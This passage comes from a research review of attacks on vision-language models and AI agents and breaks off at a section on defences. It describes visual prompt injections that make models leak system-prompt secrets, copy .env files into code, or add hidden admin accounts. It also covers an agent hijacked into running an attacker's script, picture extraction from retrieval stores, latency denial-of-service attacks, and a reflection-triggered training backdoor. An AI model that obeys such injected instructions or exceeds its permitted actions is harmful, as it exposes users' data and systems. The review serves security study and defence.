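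The team sent the finished images to four commercial models. In one test, they asked for a caption, and the attacker wanted a recommendation such as to search for a particular website. In the other, they asked a science question, and the attacker wanted the answer "None of the above". Each test used 100 images:

| Model | Caption | Science question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
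| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

An answer counted as a success if a language model rated its similarity to the target above 0.3. This threshold is loose for captions. GPT-4o's captions had an average similarity of only 0.339, so the successful ones averaged at most 0.46. A caption might pass by merely mentioning the hidden words, even if the model did not follow them as an instruction. In the question test, the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.82, which suggests that nearly all the successful answers matched the target closely.

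The attack did much worse when another team set harder goals. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran it on newer models and tried to make them either disclose a particular private fact or send an exact command to a tool. It succeeded in at most 1% of disclosure attempts and 10% of tool attempts. They also built images using three open VLMs at once, with no limit on pixel changes, but these never worked in either test.

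Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the failure. An image classifier may have 1,000 possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. A tool command with one wrong character may not run. Small differences between models can therefore prevent an attack from producing a long, exact output but still allow it to produce a short, common phrase.

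### Visible text that makes the model disclose data

Repeat-After-Me is a visual prompt injection with readable text. Earlier injections described what the attacker wanted the model to do. This one adds an instruction at the top of the image to begin the answer with particular words. To make the model output a tool command, the attacker supplies the whole command. To extract a secret, the attacker supplies only the start of a sentence for the model to complete with the secret.

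If the first wording fails, a language model proposes 32 new ones. The attack tries each on the target, another language model scores the results, and the best wording becomes the starting point for the next round. The search can run for 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries. It also reuses wordings that worked before.

Chen and colleagues used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from a user. For the disclosure test, they put an invented person's profile in the system prompt and told the model not to reveal it. The attacker sought ten facts from each of ten profiles. For the other test, they gave the model a tool that it was supposed to use only at the user's request. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the attacker's settings.

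| Model | Private fact disclosed | Tool called |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% |

These rates are the share of goals that a long search could achieve, not the chance that a single attempt will work. On Claude Opus 4.7, successful searches for a tool command took a median of 17 rounds, while on Gemini the median was one.

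The disclosure result is much stronger evidence of a leak than VMA's forced biographies. The attack did not use the private facts, and it succeeded only if the model gave the correct value from the profile, so the data must have come from the system prompt. Ordinary instructions written into the image never obtained a fact from the three commercial models, so the models probably would not have revealed the profile without the attack.

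The experiment does not test exfiltration. The model wrote the secret in its answer, which reaches the attacker only if the attacker is the user. The tool test does not test exfiltration either, because the attacker chose the whole command in advance. Bailey and colleagues' email attack made the model copy the user's text into a command, but Chen and colleagues did not try this with a secret. The secrets in their experiment were also already in the prompt, so the model did not have to find them in a document store.

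The team also tested wordings optimised for one document on another document, with a different question. The tool attack worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini, down from 47% and 85% on the original document. Images built against Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Readable text transferred far better than optimised pixels did in the same study.

The text also has to be easy to see, at least for some models. When the team reduced the contrast until the strip behind the text nearly matched the page, success fell from 47% to zero on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini still followed the text in 77% of cases. In all these tests, the image was part of the user's message. Chen and colleagues did not test images returned by a tool, but they expect the attack to be weaker there because developers train models to give tool output less authority.

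### An attack on a working agent

The same team attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read chat messages and edit files on its owner's computer. The attacker was an untrusted member of a Discord channel where the agent was active, and tried to overwrite a settings file that the agent loads into its system prompt at every startup. OpenClaw marks messages from other people as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in them.

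In a simulated version of the agent, optimised text messages failed in all 100 attempts on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler message combined with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image always came with a deceptive message, so the experiment did not measure the image's effect alone.

Chen and colleagues then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote the file with a sentence permitting actions it would normally block. After a further message, it downloaded and ran the attacker's script. The attack can therefore work outside a simulation, but a single success doesn't show how often it would. An attacker who can run programs on the owner's computer could go on to steal private files. The demonstration ended with the script, so it showed a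 loss of control over the agent but did not show that private data could be stolen.

### Forced refusals on commercial models

None of these experiments tried to make a commercial model refuse a harmless request. The closest result is from the science test by Ding and colleagues, where GPT-4o answered "None of the above" instead of giving a useful answer in 82% of cases, while Claude 4.5 did so in only 2%. That phrase is a natural reply to a multiple-choice question, so it may be easier to force than an apology unrelated to the question.

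Repeat-After-Me might be able to cause refusals, because an apology is short and the attacker knows its wording. But Chen and colleagues designed their method so that the model can obey the image and still answer the user, which means a model might apologize and then answer normally. The forced apology did lead to a full refusal in VMA's white-box attacks, but there the altered pixels could also influence the later tokens. A test on commercial models would therefore have to check whether the model answers the user's question, not just whether the reply begins with an apology.

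## Tests in complete systems: agents, document stores, shared servers and robots

A service built on a VLM also contains other software, such as queues, document stores and tools, which can weaken an attack or make it worse. Gu and colleagues describe examples of both. SlowTrack, an attack on a self-driving car's camera system, slowed object tracking 454-fold but the whole system only 28-fold, because the other stages took no longer than before. AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models, multiplied the computation by 117 when it targeted the most vulnerable model and by 2,407 when it targeted a whole path through the chain, so testing that model alone would have missed most of the increase.

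The same is true of privacy. A complete system may give the model access to private files and ways to send data out, but it may also check the model's actions before any data leaves.

### Extracting pictures from a private store

Many services look up relevant material before the model answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, attacked a version that searches a private collection of pictures and also answers with a picture. A hospital might use one to show doctors a scan similar to the one they upload. The service works in three steps:

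1. An encoder turns the user's picture into a vector.
2. The retriever finds the stored picture with the most similar vector.
3. An image generator receives both pictures and the user's text, and produces a new picture.

The attacker is an ordinary user who sees only the returned pictures and knows only what kind of pictures the store holds. The attack, called IMMRAG, has to make the retriever find a different picture each time and make the generator copy it.

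The attacker adds faint text to the submitted picture, instructing the generator to reproduce what the retriever found. The request in the text box is harmless, so a filter that reads only the text box won't detect the attack.

To reach new pictures, the attacker takes an image from their own collection and blends it pixel by pixel with one the attack has already recovered. The blend's vector tends to lie between the vectors of the two originals, where there may be stored pictures the attacker has not yet seen. The attack becomes more likely to reuse the recovered picture in later blends if the service returns something new, and less likely if it returns a duplicate.

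Jica and colleagues used three public datasets in place of confidential ones and ran 2,500 queries on each. They used two generators, the open model Lumina and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Preview, which account for the ranges below:

| Store | Pictures in store | Reached by baseline | Reached by IMMRAG | Recovered, feature match | Recovered, pixel match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images | 79,793 | 263 | 909–999 | 593–611 | 103–264 |
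| Document scans | 10,537 | 187 | 923–1,043 | 208–566 | 141–318 |
| General web images | 14,154 | 354 | 631–748 | 257–416 | 23–98 |

A picture counts as reached if the retriever fetched it, and as recovered if the generator's output also resembled it closely enough. The feature match compares details such as corners and edges, while the pixel match requires more than 80% of pixels to be nearly the same. The baseline submits the attacker's own pictures one at a time, without blending or feedback.

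The paper's headline figures, all from the feature match, are 611 radiology images (0.8% of that store), 566 document scans (5.4%) and 416 general images (2.9%). A few hundred scans would still be a serious breach if they belonged to real patients. But these figures are upper limits, because the feature match also matched 5 to 13% of pairs of unrelated pictures.

A bigger problem for documents is that neither measure shows whether the text is legible. Lumina often kept a page's layout but turned the writing into noise, so the output would reveal little more than the type of document.

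The generator also sometimes copied the image the attacker had submitted instead of the retrieved one, which discloses nothing new. On the radiology store, Gemini's outputs matched 593 different retrieved images and, by the same measure, 546 submitted ones. The two counts overlap because each submission contains part of an earlier recovery and may look like the retrieved image. Lumina made this mistake less often on the same store, with 611 matches to retrieved images and 201 to submitted ones.

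Despite these caveats, the experiment is good evidence of disclosure, because private data from the store reaches the attacker in the answer. The attacker also had to make the system find the secrets, which in the Repeat-After-Me experiment were already in the prompt.

Jica and colleagues also tested whether putting the instruction in the image weakened the attack. Over 500 queries on each store, the attack recovered 585 pictures in total with the instruction in the image and 607 with it in the text box, so an attacker loses little by avoiding the text box. The team did not run a real filter, and whether the faint text would get past one is unknown.

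This comparison also doesn't show how often the service would return a near-copy to someone who asked for a similar case. Users of a service that answers with pictures may be supposed to get near-copies, so the result is a breach only if the operator meant to keep the originals hidden.

The team built the systems themselves, without the protections a commercial service might have, and ran each test once. The retriever always returned a single picture, and returning several might make the instruction ambiguous. The last 500 queries yielded only a fifth to a third as many new finds as the first 500. But the attacker needs few pictures to start with. In a run of up to 5,000 queries, adding 50 outside pictures raised the number of radiology images reached from 264 to 793.

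A third party could plant such a picture for someone else to upload, but would lose the feedback that guides the search, and the copied image would appear on the victim's screen instead of the attacker's. IMMRAG does not apply to the more common services that answer in text, although those can leak in other ways. Jica and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Al-Lawati and Wang in which prompts alone revealed whether a particular image was in a store and extracted information attached to it.

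### Agents that read screens

An agent that works from screenshots may see a forged message next to the user's private data. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,083 tasks with forged alerts, stamps or notices inserted. The tasks covered websites, desktop and mobile apps, documents and videos.

Several of these forgeries are meant to extract private data. One is a fake security check that pops up at an online checkout, with a request for the balance of the user's cryptocurrency wallet. Another is a red stamp on a receipt, with instructions for the agent to skip redaction and send the full text to an outside address. Some altered résumés contain fake instructions from a supervisor to pass on personal details.

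The paper does not give a separate success rate for these cases. The attacks succeeded in 22 to 62.5% of website tasks, depending on the model, and in 21 to 79% of document tasks. The document figure also includes attacks that disclose nothing, such as making the agent add a false "Risk" label to a job candidate's record.

The scoring also doesn't require an actual leak. On websites, an attack counts as a success if the model chooses to click inside the forged element. In the wallet example, the agent only has to click the input field, before it has looked up or typed a balance. For documents, the model's output has to do what the attacker wanted, but no software sends that output anywhere. The results therefore show how often agents begin to follow forged instructions, and a real system could still stop them before any data leaves.

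The original system prompts made the attacks easier. The document agent, for example, was instructed to follow administrative notices in the files it read. Cui and colleagues repeated the tests with neutral prompts, which instructed the agents not to put such notices ahead of the user's request. Average success fell from 43% to 38% on websites and from 49% to 45% on documents, so the original prompts explain only a small part of the attacks' success.

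An earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench, uses 306 cases on five web platforms to test agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. Cui and colleagues also describe WASP, which distinguishes partial progress towards the attacker's goal from full success. This distinction matters for privacy because an agent may open a private file but never send it.

These benchmarks use readable messages. In 2025, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues showed that optimised pixels can also take over agents that operate a computer. Their "malicious image patches" are altered parts of the screen, such as a section of the desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media. When the agent takes a screenshot that includes a patch, it issues the attacker's commands, which could send private data to the attacker. The patches worked with different user requests and screen layouts. But the attacker needs the model's weights to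 optimise the pixels, as in the email attack by Bailey and colleagues.

### When a slow request becomes an outage

A delay causes a failure only if it uses up the time the system has to spare. Suppose a request normally takes T seconds, the system allows D seconds, and decoding takes up a share f of the normal time. Gu and colleagues calculate that the request misses its deadline only if the attack multiplies decoding time by more than

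1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a request normally takes 5 seconds, 90% of it spent decoding, and the app gives up after 30 seconds. To cause a timeout, the attack has to make decoding more than about 6.6 times as long. If the output cap allows only four times the normal length, the attack can't make a request time out.

A cap or timeout can also leave the user with an incomplete answer or none at all. In AESOP's tests of several protections, the system either processed far less data or had to discard 96.7% of it.

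A request that meets its own deadline can still delay other people if they share a queue. In a simple textbook queue, with one worker and random arrival and service times, the average wait is

average service time × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of time the worker is busy. At 80% load, a new request waits for four average service times. At 95%, it waits for 19. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called GateDrain that roughly doubled the demand on a service that was already near capacity. The slowest 1% of ordinary requests then took at least 2.3 to 12.8 times as long as before, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

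A more realistic case can use measurements by Ni and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-VL took 4.61 seconds to handle a clean request and 24.03 seconds to handle one attacked with JPPO, their method of altering both the image and the question. Suppose four workers share a queue and each handles one request at a time. Together they can do 240 seconds of work per minute. If ordinary users need 80% of that, for about 42 requests a minute, two attacked requests a minute would use up the remaining 48 seconds.

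With three attacked requests a minute, the workers receive 264 seconds of work each minute but can do only 240. The backlog grows by 24 seconds of work each minute, and after an hour a new request waits about six minutes. When the attack stops, the workers need another half hour to clear the queue.

If ordinary users needed only half the capacity, the attacker would have to send five requests a minute to fill the rest. Spare capacity therefore makes an attack harder, but the operator has to pay for it even when there is no attack.

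### The shared-worker experiment

Ni and colleagues ran this experiment on four graphics cards, with ordinary users taking up 80% of capacity. As above, they calculated the point of overload from the measured service times. For MS-COCO photos, overload would begin when adversarial images made up between 4 and 5% of all requests on Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.5 and 0.75% on BLIP-2.

BLIP-2 seems far more fragile mainly because its normal requests take only 0.42 seconds, so ordinary users can send about 457 a minute before reaching 80% of capacity. In both cases, the attacker needs only two or three requests a minute to overload the system.

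Ordinary users had to wait longer even before the overload. On Qwen2.5-VL, the time within which the server completed 95% of ordinary requests nearly doubled when 4% of requests were attacked. On BLIP-2, it became 56 times as long with only 0.5% attacked, because a request that normally takes less than half a second can get stuck behind one that takes 20 seconds.

In a second test, attacked requests made up 5% of the traffic to Qwen2.5-VL but took 23.5% of the workers' time. The load rose to 104% of capacity, and the 95th-percentile time became 43 times as long. Since a queue keeps growing at any load above 100%, a longer test would have produced a larger increase.

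Ni and colleagues turned off two features, which made the server easier to overload. One was caching, which would have let the server reuse its answer when an attacker sent the same input again. The other was continuous batching, a scheduling method that many modern servers use to keep long requests from blocking short ones.

### Do long answers slow other users on modern servers?

With continuous batching, a server works on many requests at once and generates one token for each at every step. When one answer ends, the next waiting request immediately takes its place. A long answer therefore occupies one slot while short requests continue to pass through the others.

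*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes most attacks that lengthen answers harmless to other users. The researchers ran a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, on a server with 16 slots. Even when 50 to 75% of requests came from an attack called LoopLLM, ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because all the requests still shared the chip's memory bandwidth.

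They also calculated that the average extra wait for the first token is at most the prefill time of the attacker's request divided by the number of slots. If prefill takes 0.8 seconds and there are 16 slots, the limit is 0.05 seconds, however long the attacker's answer is. But the formula applies only if the server has free memory and its load is below 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. Long answers raise the load by occupying slots for longer, so enough of them can break these conditions.

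They can also fill the memory, because the key-value cache grows with every token. A cache with room for 100,000 tokens can hold 100 requests of 1,000 tokens but only ten of 10,000. When the next request does not fit, a server that handles requests strictly in order of arrival makes all later requests wait too.

The team's own attack, Fill and Squeeze, exploits this limit. It first fills the cache with long answers, then adds smaller requests that force the server to interrupt answers in progress and later restore or recompute their cache. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the delay between tokens, without access to the server's internals.

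The table shows the average time that ordinary users waited for the first token, in seconds:

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

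Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack lengthen answers regardless of the server's state. The paper's claim that such attacks are "largely ineffective" is too broad. Engorgio had almost no effect on the wait, which supports the claim, but ExtendAttack made users of the DeepSeek model wait about 166 times as long as normal, and LoopLLM also caused long delays. ExtendAttack and LoopLLM also forced the server to interrupt running answers, a sign that they had filled the memory, while Engorgio caused no interruptions.

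Continuous batching therefore protects other users only until the slots or the memory run out. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, each worker had one slot, so a single long request could block it. A server with continuous batching and plenty of memory is probably in less danger than their results suggest. In one test by Wang, Fan and colleagues, spreading the model over eight graphics cards left enough memory to defeat Fill and Squeeze.

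The team used only text prompts. A sponge image could in principle fill the cache too, since a long answer takes up the same memory whether text or an image made it long. But with the output caps used in most tests of sponge images, an attacker would need many long answers at once to fill a large server's cache.

### Who pays for the extra work

Ni and colleagues consider their attack most relevant where users don't pay the full cost of each request, such as free services, flat-rate subscriptions and internal company tools. The provider then pays for the extra computing, which was about five to seven hours of graphics-card time per 1,000 attacked requests.

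Where users pay by the token, an attacker may mainly raise their own bill, but they do not pay for the time other users lose. At the prices Wang, Fan and colleagues assumed ($0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens), a run of Fill and Squeeze cost the attacker between $0.42 and $0.95. Charging by the token would therefore not deter someone willing to spend a dollar to disrupt a competitor's service.

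The person who sends a request may also not be the one who pays for the tokens. For example, a shop might offer its customers a free chatbot and pay a model provider by the token. If visitors uploaded sponge images, the shop would pay for the extra tokens and the provider would earn more.

### Robots and driving systems

For a robot, a correct answer can be useless if it comes too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every extra second it waits for a decision. If the car stops safely when an answer is late, the attack makes it unavailable, but if it keeps driving on old information, it may crash.

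SlowTrack is one of the few attacks that researchers have tested through to this outcome. In tests that included the car's response, about 95% of runs ended in a crash, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowTrack targets object tracking, not a VLM, so these rates don't apply to cars that use a VLM to plan. The effect of a slowdown also depends on how much time the system has. TrackFlood, another attack on object tracking, slowed the system with a perturbation budget of 8/255 but never made it miss its 33-millisecond deadline, about the time between video frames. It caused repeated misses only at a budget of 32/255, which makes the changes to the image much easier to see.

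An attacker can also slow a VLM by placing ordinary text where a robot's camera will see it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a method for finding text that makes the model take longer to reach a decision, even if the decision stays the same. The attacker could put the text on a sign, so the attack needs no access to the camera's data.

The paper contradicts itself about how realistic the tests were. Its conclusion mentions an evaluation "in a real-world robotic vehicle", but its limitations statement describes all the experiments as offline tests on still images of roads. The safer reading is that the text slowed the model under controlled conditions. No one has tested whether it would delay a moving vehicle long enough to cause harm.

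*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. The trigger is a reflection in the camera image, and it makes models such as Qwen2-VL give extremely long answers. Without a reflection, the models are about as accurate as they were before the attack, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. The attack worked from different camera angles and with reflections of different objects.

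This attack requires tampering with the model's training, so someone who can only place objects in front of a car cannot use it on an untouched model. The more likely attacker is a supplier of training data or ready-made models. Once the backdoor is in place, an ordinary reflection on the road might trigger it without further action by the attacker.

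## What has been found in products in use

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers published attacks in which an image led an AI product in use to expose private data or do something its user had not asked for. Each disclosure shows that the attack works on a particular version of a product with certain settings. It doesn't show how often criminals use the attack or how often it would fail with other settings.

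### GhostCommit: project secrets copied into source code

GhostCommit targets AI assistants that write software. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a security company's account of the attack, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on July 11, 2026. Programmers often keep a project's passwords and access keys in a file called .env, which is meant to stay private. The attack makes the assistant copy that file into code that the programmer will later publish:

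1. The attacker proposes a change to a shared project. The change, known as a pull request, adds a picture and a text file of rules for AI assistants, and the rules refer to the picture.
2. The project's maintainers accept the change.
3. Some days later, a developer asks an assistant for an ordinary piece of new code. The assistant reads the rules, opens the picture and follows the instructions written in it. It adds the contents of the secrets file to the new code as a list of numbers.
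4. The developer publishes the code, and the attacker turns the numbers back into text.

*Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a test with the coding tool Cursor running Claude Sonnet. The assistant wrote 311 numbers that decoded to the exact text of the secrets file. This result would pass the secret-swap test, because the attacker didn't know the file's contents and a different file would have produced different numbers.

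The software vendor Hyrax (2026) points out that the instructions in the picture were in readable text, so the attack relied on nobody looking at the image. Two automatic code reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, did not flag the attack. CodeRabbit skips images by default, and even a picture labelled as an attack drew no warning. Programs that search code for leaked passwords also missed the numbers, because a list of numbers doesn't look like a password. The researchers then built a reviewer that also reads images. In a test on 80 new pull requests, it caught every version of the attack that hid its instructions in a picture. This suggests that the existing reviewers failed because they did not process images, rather than because the attack is hard to recognise.

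The coding tool mattered more than the model inside it. Cursor and Antigravity exposed the secrets with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried, including the same Sonnet model that leaked the file in the other two tools, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). A coding tool controls which files the model reads, which rules it should trust and what it may do without asking. Neither Malwarebytes nor Antipov says how many times the researchers ran each combination, so the refusals don't prove that Claude Code is immune. In one run, Claude Opus wrote the secret into the code, then recognised the trick and deleted the secret.

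The victim never has to open the picture, but the maintainers must accept the change, a developer must use a susceptible tool in a folder that contains the secrets, and the finished code must end up where the attacker can read it. To gauge how easily a change gets accepted, the researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 active public projects and found that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a program. That figure may overstate a stranger's chances, because maintainers probably accept more changes without review when they come from colleagues.

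The researchers notified the makers of the affected tools before publishing. Malwarebytes and Antipov report no response from them.

### InkJect: a hidden account on a website

The security company DeepKeep described a similar attack, InkJect, in July 2026. The attacker again puts a picture in a public software project. When a user asks a model to build something from that project, the model opens the picture as part of the job, so the user doesn't have to upload or open it.

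This time the words are hard for people or security software to detect. One version uses white or nearly white text on a white background. The other uses text so tilted or distorted that optical character recognition (OCR) fails, which many filters rely on to turn pictures of text into characters they can check. The model could still read both.

In the InkJect test that IT-Online describes, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account. The attacker had chosen the account's login details and so had full access to the website's controls, which in security terms is a loss of integrity. The attacker could later use the account to read whatever the site stored about its members, but the reported test exposed no data.

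DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that all four followed the hidden instructions in both versions. IT-Online reports that success rates varied between the models. Both statements can be true if each model obeyed at least once, but neither account gives the rates, so it's unclear whether the attack usually works. DeepKeep says the models would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that existing filters are not enough.

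DeepKeep's attack worked with nearly invisible text, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack stopped working on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they made the text faint. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues tested newer models and required an exactly correct tool command, while DeepKeep's model only had to add a feature to a website, in any way.

DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither account of the attack includes a reply from the two companies.

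### Text that appears when software shrinks the picture

A careful person could have found GhostCommit's instructions by opening the picture, and InkJect's by raising the contrast. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack that these checks would miss, because the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees.

Many products shrink large images before passing them to the model. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each group of pixels and drops the others, so reducing the width and height to a quarter keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 6% of the picture, controls the entire image the model receives, while the user sees the original photo with some scattered specks.

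Other methods take a weighted average of pixels, so the attacker changes those with the largest weights. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on one common method that uses a picture with large dark areas. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and black lettering became visible.

The attacker calculates these pixel changes much as in a white-box attack, but against the resizing software instead of the model. The attacker therefore does not need the model's weights, but does need to know how the product resizes images, because each resizing method requires a different picture. Trail of Bits identified each product's method with test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each method distorts differently.

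The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that runs in a text window. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. Instructions appeared in the smaller version of the picture, which the window did not show. The model followed them and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

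The victim had to upload the picture but didn't have to approve anything, because Trail of Bits had used the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every action automatically. A confirmation step would have given the victim a chance to stop the email.

This is stronger evidence of exfiltration than the email attack by Bailey and colleagues, because the data left the user's account. In the email attack, the model wrote a command but no software carried it out. However, Trail of Bits describes a single successful run and gives no success rate.

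The hidden text also reached the model in Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Trail of Bits describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so a user who checked it would not have seen the version the model received. The post contains no response from Google or Genspark.

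### Faint text in browser screenshots

Also in 2025, the security team at Brave, a browser company, reported that web pages could contain instructions too faint for a person to notice but readable to an AI assistant in a screenshot. The affected products included Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's description of such attacks as "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

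A browser assistant can reach private data without an extra connection like Zapier, because the user may already be signed in to a bank or email account. Brave warns that a signed-in user's request to summarise a Reddit post could be enough for an attacker to steal money or private information. The warning describes a possible theft rather than a confirmed one.

Brave makes a competing browser, but its argument doesn't depend on a flaw specific to Comet. Any assistant that reads a page and can act in the user's accounts has to distinguish the user's instructions from text a stranger put on the page. MMA-SafetyBench found the same difficulty in laboratory tests of agents, using forged messages that were easy to see.

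### Why readable instructions were enough

All of these attacks give the model text to read, rather than the optimised pixel patterns that dominate the white-box research. The image-scaling attack calculates precise pixel changes, but only to produce readable text.

Attackers have a good reason to prefer text to optimised pixels. Optimised pixels have transferred badly to GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whereas DeepKeep was able to use one text-based approach on four models from two companies. Optimised pixels might become more useful against products built on open models.

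The amount of harm depended on what each product was allowed to do. In GhostCommit, the assistant could read the secrets file and write to code that the developer would publish. In the scaling attack, the assistant could read a calendar and send email. A chatbot without access to files or tools would at most respond to the same images with a strange answer or disclose something already in the conversation.

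An agent with this much access can also expose data without an attacker. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations were public on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The developers had asked AI coding agents to attach screenshots to their work for review, and the agents posted them publicly. The images were themselves the private data, not adversarial inputs. Glow counted data that was actually exposed, whereas GhostCommit and the calendar attack were researchers' demonstrations, so the largest of these exposures so far came from agents doing routine work carelessly.

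### Image files that crash the server

A picture can also disrupt a service before the model processes it. Programs such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server run models for many users at once. In a service that accepts images, a program must unpack each file, resize the picture and cut it into patches. A mistake in this code may let a single file crash the program or use up its memory.

A single-colour picture of 20,000 × 20,000 pixels can fit in a file of little more than a megabyte, because the same value repeats throughout. Unpacked at three bytes per pixel, it takes up 1.2 gigabytes of memory. A server that checks only file size would accept it, and a few dozen such uploads at once could exhaust the server's memory.

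Other flaws involve memory corruption, in which a request makes a program overwrite memory it should leave alone. This can crash the program or, at worst, let the attacker run commands on the machine. Trail of Bits lists a flaw of this type in Triton among its 2025 disclosures. The listing doesn't connect the flaw with images, so it is an example of a general weakness in serving software, not of an image attack.

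Security advisories may describe both software flaws and sponge images as "denial of service", but they differ in ways that matter to an operator:

| | Sponge image | Flaw in the serving software |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model's learned behaviour | A mistake in the code that handles the file |
| Where it works | The same model, whichever program runs it | The same version of the program, often with any model |
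| What the operator sees | A successful request with a long answer | A crash, an error or a sudden rise in memory use |
| Effect of an output cap | Limits the damage | None, if the crash comes before the first token |
| Usual remedy | Limits on output, or changes to the model | A software update |

A software flaw can be more serious than sponge images when it is first discovered, since one request may stop the service for everyone using the machine. An update can fix the flaw completely, but no single update removes the weakness behind sponge images, because the model has no fixed rule for when an answer is long enough.

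### What is known about real attacks

Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on October 7, 2026. The emails carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen passwords or malicious software. They also contained hidden text that could make the reader's AI assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent.

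Barracuda gave other examples with goals much like those of the image attacks. One was a request meant to make a customer-support bot reveal its configuration, and another was a web page of programming advice that could make a coding assistant add code that steals login details. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also observed hidden instructions on live websites.

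The hiding methods Barracuda lists all use text, such as invisible lettering and comments in a page's code. Its findings therefore show that attackers have a motive for visual prompt injection, but not that they already use images. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Neither the product disclosures above nor Barracuda's examples include a sponge image or a forced refusal. Their absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because an operator could easily overlook either one.

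Suppose a service handles a million requests a day with an average answer of 300 tokens. If 1,000 of those requests contained sponge images that each produced 2,048 tokens, the day's total would rise by about 0.6%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Ordinary users also ask for long answers, and models sometimes get stuck in loops without an attack. To prove that an image caused the extra length, the operator would need to compare it with the clean version, which perhaps only the attacker has.

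In the test by Ni and colleagues, two or three attacked requests a minute overloaded four graphics cards, so a small service would notice the effect, but its staff might blame a busy period or a software fault. A forced refusal is even harder to recognise as an attack, because models sometimes refuse harmless questions anyway. The user sees an apology and will probably rephrase the question or give up.

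Operators who discover such an attack have little reason to report it publicly, because doing so could embarrass them and give other attackers ideas. Many countries require companies to report breaches of personal data, but a slow answer or a needless refusal would rarely fall under those rules.

Attacks like GhostCommit are easier for outside researchers to study because public software projects keep a history of every accepted change. A successful attack would leave the picture, the rules that refer to it and the disguised list of numbers in that history. Researchers could search many projects for that combination and estimate how often someone has tried the attack, without relying on victims to notice or report it.

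## Trials of defences and what they cost ordinary users

An operator who can't tell which images are adversarial can still limit the harm they do. Defences can act on the image, the model's answer or the server's queue, or restrict what an agent may read and send. Each also interferes with some ordinary requests.

A trial gives better evidence of how well a defence works if the attacker could adapt to it. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and searches for an image that works despite it. Most trials applied the defence to images the researchers had already built, which may make the defence look stronger than it is.

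### Altering the image before the model reads it

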